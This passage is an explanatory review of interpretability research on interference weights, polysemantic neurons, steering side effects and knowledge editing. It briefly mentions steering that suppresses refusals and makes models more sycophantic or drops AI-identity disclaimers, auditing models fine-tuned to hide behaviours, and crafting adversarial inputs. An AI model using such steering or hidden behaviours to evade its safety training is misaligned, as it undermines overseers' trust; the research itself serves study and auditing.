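In larger models, the strongest connections often look meaningful. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) applied three criteria, such as whether the tokens are variants of one word, to the ten or hundred output tokens that each latent promotes most. In two sizes of Gemma 2, 24% and 26% of latents met all three. Removing such a latent changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents of similar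 size.

This shows that the connections are strong, but not that they are useful. Removing the connection from "IN" to "utions" would also change the score of "utions" a lot, but would barely affect the model's predictions. A coherent list of tokens doesn't rule out interference either. The Arabic-script tokens also form a coherent group, and if related tokens have overlapping output directions, interference that affects one will affect the others. The share of latents that pass also depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose by inspecting examples.

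Large models may have a very large number of meaningless connections. Turner and colleagues recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connect pairs of features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

### Whether better features would leave fewer connections

Turner and colleagues think the main obstacle to a readable wiring diagram is their choice of features, not the way they score connections. The same computation can need many connections with one set of features and few with another. Suppose the model has learned that tokens that end a word often come before tokens that begin one. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, this rule needs a million token-to-token connections. With one feature for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it needs one connection between the two features, plus 2,000 to link them to their tokens.

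On this view, many of the helpful connections are fragments of general rules, and the right features would allow one to discard nearly everything else. This is a conjecture, since nobody has found such features even for this small model. The current features could be improved, because several transcoder latents are polysemantic, and the four attention heads probably are too. But better features alone would not remove interference. As long as many features share the 256 dimensions, there will be spurious connections between them, and an analyst will still need a score to filter these out.

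Researchers have also tried to reduce the number of connections during training. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a way to train a transcoder so that two latents are either connected or not. Others train the language model itself with few nonzero weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), up to 20–30% of the high-impact weights in such models passed an interpretability test, compared with 0–3% in ordinary models.

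### Whether safety research can ignore interference weights

Olah and colleagues suggest that whether these connections matter depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what training has taught a model to do could reasonably ignore connections that exist only because the stream is narrow. But the model still uses these connections whenever their sources are active, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

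They think alignment research, which concerns a model's aims more than its accidental failures, can probably mostly ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny. If interference weights do matter for alignment, a filtered wiring diagram would leave out part of what a safety researcher needs to know.

The effectiveness formula averages over ordinary text, where the other routes keep the probability of "utions" after "IN" close to zero. On an unusual input that weakened those routes, the same connection could change the output substantially.

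The average also hides connections that matter only rarely. The cutoff that removes 85% of connections would discard, along with the noise, a connection that changed the output by 0.08 nats on only five of the 537 million tokens, even if it helped every time. Safety researchers may be looking for behaviour that appears only in such rare circumstances.

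## The dispute over what single neurons mean

Turner and colleagues replaced their model's neurons with transcoder latents before reading any connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives the usual reason, that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that vary with context. Much of the field has held this view since about 2020. In autumn 2026, researchers at the AI company Goodfire and elsewhere began to argue that it is largely wrong. If they are right, each layer of neurons already has a set of meaningful directions, one per neuron, and nobody needs a sparse autoencoder to estimate them.

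### Cats, cars and dogs

The best-known polysemantic neuron responds strongly to cat faces and the fronts of cars. It is in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied closely. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also described a circuit in the same network where a car feature seemed to spread over a set of neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in these neurons so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. They used this example to introduce superposition.

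Single neurons looked harder to interpret in language models. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to correspond to clean features, and two measurements from 2023 were consistent with this. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 and tested how well the explanations predicted the neurons' activations. By their most lenient measure, about 1.7% of the neurons had a good explanation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had a person rate neurons in a small one-layer model on a rubric with a maximum score of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

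A neuron may get a low score of this kind either because it has no single meaning or because it has one that the rater or the explaining model failed to find.

### Features that share a neuron by chance

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, described how features can end up on the same neuron when the network has plenty of neurons to spare. Even a truly mixed neuron therefore does not prove that the network had too few neurons.

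Their explanation starts from a penalty on the total activation of the neurons. A feature direction of length one has a total activation of √m if it is spread evenly over m neurons, but only 1 if it lies on a single neuron. The penalty therefore pushes each feature onto one neuron, usually the one where its random starting weight was largest. Two features can easily end up on the same neuron. If n features are each assigned at random to one of m neurons, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/(2m). For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five pairs, even though at least 900 neurons remain unused.

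Whether two features continue to share a neuron depends on the signs of their weights. If both weights are positive, each feature registers as the other, and training tends to push them apart. If one is positive and the other negative, a ReLU readout removes the interference, and nothing pushes them apart. About half of the collisions should therefore survive.

Adding neurons reduces this kind of mixing slowly, because doubling their number only halves the number of collisions. It is not known how common these accidental collisions are in large language models.

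### The two old examples reconsidered

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, withdrew both InceptionV1 examples in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay that he describes as informal and as a working hypothesis. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts have in common. Pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat also activate the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels have the opposite effect, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, Leiphone's Chinese news report on the essay.

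The original mistake came partly from the tools. Researchers used to find out what a neuron detects by adjusting an artificial image until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, so the artificial images tended to have whiskers and fur even when the neuron detected something else. Cammarata's team kept the artificial images closer to the activations that real images produce, and also examined what suppresses each neuron.

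They similarly reinterpreted the "dog" neurons as detectors of symmetrical objects that face the viewer, which include cars seen from the front. According to Leiphone, the signal then continues to later circuits for cars and for dogs. Cammarata found no later neuron that reads the combination as a hidden "car", and knows of no other published circuit like the one *Zoom In* described.

"V shape" is a better name than "cat or car" because it can be used to predict how the neuron responds to images that were not used to choose it, such as the fireboat. But it is also more abstract, which makes it easy to apply too broadly. Its accuracy depends on how often V shapes in general activate the neuron, and on whether later layers use the neuron's output to detect V shapes.

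### What small vision networks do when they run out of room

The two reinterpreted examples provide little evidence about the rest of InceptionV1, whose last layer seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to weak tools and to architectural flaws that overloaded the later layers. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He found 99–100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer easy to interpret.

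He then trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. One neuron in a small network might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition explained mixed neurons, single neurons in the small networks should have responded to unrelated things.

A harsher test used 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1 that signals cannot bypass. Leiphone reports that Cammarata cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, and did the work of ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. Two others responded to various kinds of circle.

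The result for layer 3b is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because curves appear somewhere in almost every photograph, and in the small autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, unrelated features share dimensions only when they are sparse. The theory also predicts that common features will merge if they tend to occur together, as they do in the Wikipedia autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues. The later layers are a better test because they represent kinds of object, and most images contain only a few. But the full-sized InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons in its last layer and 1,000 classes to distinguish, so only the smaller versions have a real shortage of neurons. A language model has to represent far more than 1,000 things, and most of them are much rarer than these classes.

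### Counting the jobs of a neuron in Qwen3-32B

Neurons in most current language models have two reading vectors, which I will call g and u for gate and up. For a residual stream vector h, the activation is

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

SiLU is a smooth variant of the ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If g·h is large and positive, the gate is open, and the activation a has the same sign as u·h. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed output vector, so it can either add or subtract w depending on the sign of a. Cammarata calls these two signs the neuron's poles and describes each separately.

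In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that

- about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots;
- about 7% have two related jobs;
- about 2–4% are not yet understood.

These figures count poles instead of neurons. If 90% of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Those two jobs could also be unrelated, as in the small autoencoder's opposite pairs and Lecomte and colleagues' accidental collisions, and a count by poles would still record both poles as clean. This matters little for reading the neuron, because the sign of its activation distinguishes the two features, but changing the activation to increase one feature will decrease the other.

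The estimate also depends on the threshold below which activations are ignored. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people close to Trump. Cammarata finds that including weaker activations adds related concepts more often than it makes a neuron unintelligible. Some of the apparent extra concepts were artifacts of his tool, which looked only at earlier text and so missed, for example, that the *Titanic* neuron often activates just before the word "boat". Counting only strong activations, he estimates from fairly small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against relying on any single score.

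*Neurons Speak in Ranges* examines a wider range of activations and reaches a different conclusion. Even neurons that matter a lot for one concept were consistently polysemantic, but each concept tended to produce activations of its own typical size, with little overlap between concepts. A neuron might have activations around 2 for one concept and around 6 for another. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would miss the first concept, even though the next layer also receives the weaker activations.

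### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined a spelling pattern with home improvement for no reason.

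Recursive generalization differs from superposition in how features come to share a neuron. Under superposition, two features can share a neuron because they rarely interfere, and many other pairings would have worked almost as well. In recursive generalization, by contrast, each new feature the neuron represents is closely related to an earlier one, though the first and last may be unrelated.

In an example of such a chain from Leiphone, a neuron for fields of yellow rapeseed flowers might come to respond to other yellow things, then to round ones, to dogs in flower fields and eventually to broccoli. Even if every step makes sense, no one would expect a neuron named "rapeseed" to respond to broccoli. The chain explains how the neuron got its meanings, but the neuron still has several.

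A chain this loose could connect almost any two things, so the hypothesis needs a control, such as measuring how often people find an equally plausible chain between features chosen at random. Observing the steps during training is better evidence than finding a chain afterwards. Cammarata observed some of the least interpretable neurons in InceptionV1 as the network was retrained, and he reports that they were starting to respond to features related to those they already detected.

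### Small circuits made of neurons

Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI research organisation, and Stanford University provided a different kind of evidence in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They asked how many neurons it takes to explain one behaviour, without first deciding what each neuron means.

The researchers studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". Each sentence is paired with one whose subject differs in number, here "The athletes that the managers like". The researchers scored the neurons using 300 such pairs for each of four sentence patterns. A neuron's score is the change in its activation between the two sentences, multiplied by an estimate of how much that activation affects the model's preference for one verb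 form over the other. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and tested the model on 40 new pairs per pattern.

They measured the result in two ways:

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with no neurons) / (preference of the full model − preference with no neurons)

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's neurons set to their averages and all the others left unchanged. "No neurons" here means that every neuron is set to its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

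About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. These counts treat the same neuron at two positions in the text as two neurons. The model has about 459,000 neurons in total. Circuits of sparse autoencoder latents were no smaller for the same accuracy.

Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders over neurons, and Arora and colleagues found two reasons. First, researchers had often treated the neuron layer's output as "the neurons", although a matrix had already mixed the neurons' activations into the residual stream, which has no special axes. Using the activations from before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second reason was how researchers estimated each neuron's effect, and a better method closed the rest of the gap.

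The researchers also traced a two-step question, from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

These results do not require the neurons to be monosemantic. A neuron that helps with plural subjects could also respond to Arabic text, and the test would not show it because its sentences contain no Arabic. The results do undermine a practical argument for sparse autoencoders, which is that circuits of neurons are too large to study. A circuit of neurons also needs no correction term, since it consists of parts of the original model.

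### Strong activations and short descriptions

In November 2026, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small groups of neurons called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

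They then asked what a neuron computes rather than which texts activate it. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later ones it affected, and grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Activations on very different texts can belong to the same mode if the model handles the texts in the same way. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but others had a few. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

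Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Another model used these descriptions to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because almost any description related to Colorado will separate passages about Colorado from random ones. The 95% figure also overstates how useful the descriptions would be on ordinary text. If a neuron activated in 1% of passages, and the model had the same 5% error rate on passages that activate it and passages that don't, the model would correctly pick 95 of every 10,000 passages and wrongly pick 495, so only about one in six of its picks would be right.

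In a harder test, a model predicted the neuron's activation token by token from the description. The researchers then switched the neuron off and substituted the predicted activations. In passages where the neuron is strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible substitute could have repaired. This tests functional substitution, the fourth of Shi and colleagues' six levels of claim, but only for one neuron at a time. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

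### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons from the output side in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Their work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it is a useful check from outside Goodfire.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, but in both cases it raises the score of the token "John". An earlier automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention the name.

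Shone and Dunlap sampled cases in which neurons were active and interpreted the vector that each neuron added to the residual stream. In about 1% of cases or fewer, the neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

A neuron's output vector is fixed, so the neuron can write "John" in one context and an unrelated word in another only if the vector contains both or the neuron's activation changes sign. The 1% figure is good evidence that few vectors contain both. It does not apply to a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, because that neuron never adds both at once.

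The "John" neuron also shows that a neuron can have different meanings as a detector and as an output. An analyst who sees it active cannot tell whether the text is about computer security or the Bible, but can predict fairly well how the neuron will affect the next token.

This may limit its value for monitoring. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* uses neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models deliberately fine-tuned to have them.

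### Larger models need more neurons

The most detailed reply so far concerns the claim that few neurons matter at a time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that Tigges and colleagues had measured this in only one model, and extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the reply gives the share of neurons that must be kept on every token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

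In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, this share falls as the models grow. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rises.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
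| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that is active on every token. If one includes it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces that share to 12% at the same loss.

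inneratom-ai raises a further doubt about mixture-of-experts models. Their neurons look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness there comes from the sorting. This may not apply to the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, and inneratom-ai has yet to run the check on it.

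A large number of active neurons does not make any of them polysemantic, since a bigger model stores more information and may use more neurons that each have a clear function. The number matters because of interference. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions, so 286,000 active neurons per token is about 4,600 per layer. If these all wrote unrelated features at equal strength along random directions, the interference from one layer would typically be √(4,600/5,376) ≈ 0.93 times as large as the signal from any one neuron. The model works, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Probably most of the neurons write weakly, and many contribute to the same features. To the extent that neurons share features, later layers read them in groups.

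### Objections to the broader claim

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) questions how much the work changes, arguing that the results depend on which texts the researchers sampled. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate how a model will behave in new situations, so a description of a neuron should predict more than one could guess from reading the prompt. The post lists kinds of text for testing this, including patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, gibberish, tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts and attempts to get around safety training.

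This objection applies most directly to the weak activations. They have little effect on average loss, but an average over ordinary text can mask a large effect on a few unusual inputs, as with the rarely used connections in Turner and colleagues' model.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, includes objections from three researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and thinks the post gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture of interpretability.

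Potts was responding to the essay. The later studies by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap provide more than a hunch. Hilton's objection could still hold even if every neuron had a clear name. A list of names for 1.6 million neurons, about as many as Qwen3-32B has, would not explain how they work together to write a proof or deceive a user.

### Compression in the stream, not in the neurons

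The theory of superposition could still be right if single neurons turn out to be mostly clean, because it may apply to a different part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

One reason is that the stream has to compress more. In Llama 3.1 8B, 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or about 112 neurons per dimension. Each layer alone has 14,336 neurons, 3.5 times as many as the stream has dimensions.

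Noise is another reason for a neuron to stand for a single feature. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the interference in each neuron's input has a typical size of 0.16, and a neuron with a threshold of 0.5 would remove nearly all of it. This works if the neuron's activation stands for one feature. If eight unrelated features share the neuron, it activates for any of them, and the network needs several neurons per feature to identify which one was present. Linsefors thinks such error correction is probably not worth the extra neurons. Adler and Shavit's calculations support this view, since computing with features that share neurons takes far more width than storing them.

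Linsefors also cites a method from Goodfire that splits a model's weights into separately used parts. The method found fewer active parts in the neuron layers than there are neurons. If each neuron did several unrelated jobs, one would expect more parts than neurons. However, a method like this may miss parts that the model rarely uses.

The argument is about models that are close to full capacity. A network with spare capacity does not need superposition anywhere, but its neurons could still mix features by chance, as Lecomte and colleagues found. Compression in the neurons is also possible, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim showed by training a 50-neuron network on the fourth power of the error.

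### Directions that are not neurons

Three groups using different methods recently found that neurons in current language models are usable units, which makes it hard to maintain that they are generally arbitrary mixtures. The low scores of 2023 must partly reflect the tools of the time. The evidence is strongest for large activations on ordinary text. How many neurons have exactly one meaning depends on how a meaning is defined. inneratom-ai has announced an independent test of the 90% figure.

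However, most directions that researchers use are not neurons. For example, a probe for French text or a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is usually a direction in the residual stream, which has no neurons or special axes. Each neuron's output vector is also a direction in the residual stream. Even if each of the 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had only one meaning, their output vectors could not all be at right angles to each other in 4,096 dimensions. A later neuron that reads one of them will therefore also pick up some of the others.

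Combinations of neurons can also have meanings of their own, though Cammarata acknowledges that how much they matter is an open question. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. The group therefore represents the fact, even though each neuron can be interpreted on its own. Similarly, the French-text neuron in the larger Pythia model had a clear meaning, but switching it off barely affected the model's predictions.

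An arbitrary direction is even less certain to have a stable meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how much of the vector one adds.

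## Steering, editing and adversarial inputs that move several features at once

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations. If the direction means only "French", steering with it should make the model treat the text as more French and change nothing else. Any side effects are evidence about what else the direction means.

### What adding a vector does to every feature

Steering replaces the activation vector h with h + α·v, where v is a direction of length one and α is the strength. If a later part of the model reads feature j with the vector r_j, the readout changes by α(r_j·v), the strength times the overlap, as in the first section's example of French and dogs. In a model with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, adding five units of the French direction raises the readout for Occitan, which has an overlap of 0.5 with French, by 2.5. The readout for a typical unrelated feature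 moves by only 0.08, up or down. If readouts below 0.5 had no effect on later layers, the change in Occitan would begin to matter at a strength of 1, and the change in a typical unrelated feature at a strength of 32. Mild steering should therefore affect close features, and very strong steering should also affect unrelated ones, which are far more numerous.

On this simple account, every readout changes in proportion to the strength, and adding two vectors changes it by the sum of their separate effects. The layers of a real model are not linear, so this can hold only approximately. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives the version for small strengths:

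change in feature j ≈ α · (gradient of feature j at h) · v

The gradient replaces the fixed reading vector. The gradient depends on h, so the same v can affect the same feature differently in different texts.

Steering can also affect features that don't overlap with the steering vector v. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* explains that adding a vector changes both the angle and the length of the activation vector h, and that transformers rescale h before most computations. Suppose the added vector αv is at right angles to h and has the same length. The sum is 1.41 times as long as h, so after rescaling, every feature in h that doesn't overlap with v has 71% of its former strength.

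### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers towards only one of four tasks at a time, depending on its strength. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. In another experiment, two vectors each steer towards a different task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt presents these results as counterexamples to two principles Chris Olah set out in 2024: that a stronger feature has a longer vector, and that features combine by adding their vectors.

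Simple overlap does not predict the four-task result. A vector that overlaps with four task directions would move all four readouts at every strength. Thresholds could make the tasks start at different strengths, but each task would then stay on as the strength increased.

Competition between outputs could switch a task off again. Suppose four tokens have the scores 0, α − 1, 2α − 3 and 3α − 6. The first token scores highest when α is below 1, the second between 1 and 2, the third between 2 and 3, and the fourth above 3, even though every score is linear in α. This would explain four different single-word answers. But writing with negative sentiment takes many tokens in many contexts, and the scores would have to cross at the right strengths in all of them, so nonlinear processing between the steered layer and the output is a more likely explanation.

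The result for the sum is easier to reconcile with overlap. Suppose each of three tasks has a readout that begins at 0, and the task starts when its readout reaches 1. One vector changes the three readouts by 2, −2 and 0.7, and the other changes them by −2, 2 and 0.7. Each vector alone starts only its own task, but their sum changes the readouts by 0, 0 and 1.4, which starts only the third. Everything before the threshold is linear. Naming each vector after the task it starts is still wrong, because each is a mixture of several features, and testing it on its own task doesn't reveal the others. So a vector can steer reliably towards a task without being that task's feature direction.

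### Whether trained vectors tell us about other directions

One objection is that nobody would have come across these vectors without searching for them. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the search can adjust 4,096 numbers, so it can find very unusual directions. The experiments prove that such directions exist, but not that they are common.

Hewitt replies that vectors trained by gradient descent are no less natural than the usual alternatives, such as directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary or the average difference between activations with and without a property. The trained vectors generally steer better and damage the text less, and Hewitt asks anyone who thinks naturalness matters to define it. He accepts that some directions may behave linearly, and objects only to relying on any given direction to do so.

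*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) examined vectors that were computed from activation differences rather than trained. These vectors steered better when the differences from separate examples pointed the same way, and were unreliable when the behaviour had no coherent direction. One can always compute an average difference, even when it corresponds to nothing in the model.

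Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found an example closer to Hewitt's. In the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, one latent is most active where the model says it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. Adding the latent's direction at a strength of 1,000 eliminated the disclaimers, when it should have produced more. At 500, about a third of the activations' average length, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. In Gemma 2 2B, subtracting a similar direction replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we", while the text stayed coherent.

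An ordinary dictionary direction can therefore also have different kinds of effects at different strengths. It isn't clear how often this happens. The researchers screened the 50 highest-ranked latents in Qwen and found no other coherent switch, but they attribute this to the model's text degenerating at the strengths where its style changed, so the result doesn't show that switches are rare.

### Measured side effects on other features

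Duan steered with 300 latents in each of four language models and counted how many latents in a later layer changed noticeably. In GPT-2-small, latents with close neighbours in the dictionary caused more changes, as expected if features overlap (rank correlation 0.47). In Pythia-70M, the geometry of the directions hardly predicted the number of changes. The best single predictor in that model and in Llama 3.1 8B was how strongly the latent's direction acts on the output tokens.

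The size of the later changes relative to the effect on the output also varied. In Llama, Duan used several such statistics to pick latents that should steer cleanly. These latents caused about a quarter fewer later changes per unit of effect than latents predicted to steer badly. Side effects are therefore partly predictable, but crowding in the dictionary is not a general explanation for them.

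The same measurements suggest that a direction's main effect can vary too. For each latent, Duan compared the change in the output scores on each text with the average change over all texts. The average cosine between the two, ignoring sign, was 0.80 to 0.88 in Pythia-70M but only about 0.2 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, where the same addition changed the output in quite different ways on different texts.

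To separate the effect of overlapping directions from that of similar meanings, *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of latents whose directions overlapped but whose written descriptions had little in common. In Pythia-70M and GPT-2-small, steering with one latent made the output more similar to the other's typical tokens. The shift was larger for pairs with more overlap, even after the researchers controlled for the remaining similarity between the descriptions.

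This is good evidence that directions with unrelated labels can affect each other, but weaker evidence that a shortage of dimensions is the reason. Some of the pairs had an overlap above 0.4, roughly ten times that of random directions in these models, so the labels may have missed a connection, or the autoencoder may have mixed the features together. When Gong and colleagues replaced the dictionary directions with gradients computed from tokens, the effects were about ten times larger and depended much less on the overlap between the latents.

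Side effects can also appear when several small changes combine. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three latents in Qwen related to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three at that strength produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount. The damage therefore depends on the directions changed as well as the total size of the change.

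The researchers conclude that the three latents can substitute for one another, but the model needs at least one of them. A simpler possibility is that each suppression slightly weakens the same later features, and only the combined effect is large enough to break the answer. The usual checks for repeated or unusually short text also missed damage in some answers whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

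Steering a model towards or away from a whole behaviour tends to affect related behaviours more than unrelated ones. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports side effects on social behaviours and moral or political judgments of more than 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and up to about 5% in other models, while side effects on reasoning stayed below 2%. For example, suppressing refusals made the models more sycophantic. But the side effects varied with the steering method as well as the model and the behaviour, so some of them must come from the choice of vector.

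Training documents may also link two behaviours that seem unrelated. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional character who loves both owls and acacia trees. They then trained the models only to name the owl as their favourite animal, and the models began to prefer acacias too. Across three such characters and two models, the untrained behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, and in none when the models had not been trained on the documents.

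Training on a different behaviour, such as a love of cats, brought out the coupled behaviour in at most 10% of answers. Two behaviours could also be connected through a third, even when no document described the two together. Steering towards one behaviour could bring out the behaviour coupled to it without further training.

Owls and acacias are unrelated in meaning, but they occur together in the documents, so they are close features in the sense used here. The side effect could come from overlapping directions or from a learned step from one feature to the other, so an edit can reveal a connection between two features without showing that their directions overlap.

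### Changing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. A common method adds a matrix u·kᵀ to one layer's weights, where k is the pattern of activity that identifies the subject and u produces the new answer. For any other input x to that layer, the edit adds (k·x)·u to the output. The edit therefore affects other facts in proportion to how much their patterns overlap with k, just as steering affects overlapping features.

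*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) studied the damage in a two-layer transformer trained on artificial facts. Three circles each held the same 2,048 entities in a different random order, and each fact stated which entity was one to four steps from another in either direction. The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, and its activations formed rings that matched the circles.

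The researchers then made single edits that moved an entity's neighbour to a false position. The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy on a circle that the editing method was meant to protect.

| Distance between the old and new answers | Loss of accuracy on the protected circle |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.9 percentage points |
| 2 steps | 66.7 points |
| 3 steps | 75.5 points |
| 4 steps | 75.4 points |

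Two steps on such a large circle are almost exactly twice as far as one, but the loss is 35 times as large. Proportional side effects could still explain this if the edit pushed many facts past the point where another answer scores higher. Edits that corrected one of the model's own mistakes also reduced accuracy by about 22 points on average, both on the edited circle and on each of the two unrelated ones.

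Accuracy fell as the distances between the entities' activations became more distorted, and this distortion explained 90% of the variation in the accuracy loss. The distortion measure is the size of the change in these distances divided by their original size. It averaged 1.8 for one step and about 22 for two. If the published values are ratios, as the definition implies, the edits did more than rearrange the ring, because rearranging the same points could not raise the measure above 1.41. In that case the distances must have grown many times over, which would be a much more general disruption than slight interference between overlapping facts.

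Nishi and colleagues found a milder version in Llama 3 8B. They made 36 edits that inserted false claims about the months, such as that August comes eight months after January. The further the false answer was from the true one, the more the edit distorted the model's ring-shaped representation of the months, and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. The researchers suggest that edits can damage unrelated facts because superposition leads the model to store them in overlapping subspaces. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

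### Adversarial inputs and worst-case interference

Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, may work through the same overlaps between features. Ordinary inputs activate unrelated features in combinations whose interference mostly cancels, but an attacker can choose a combination whose interference adds up.

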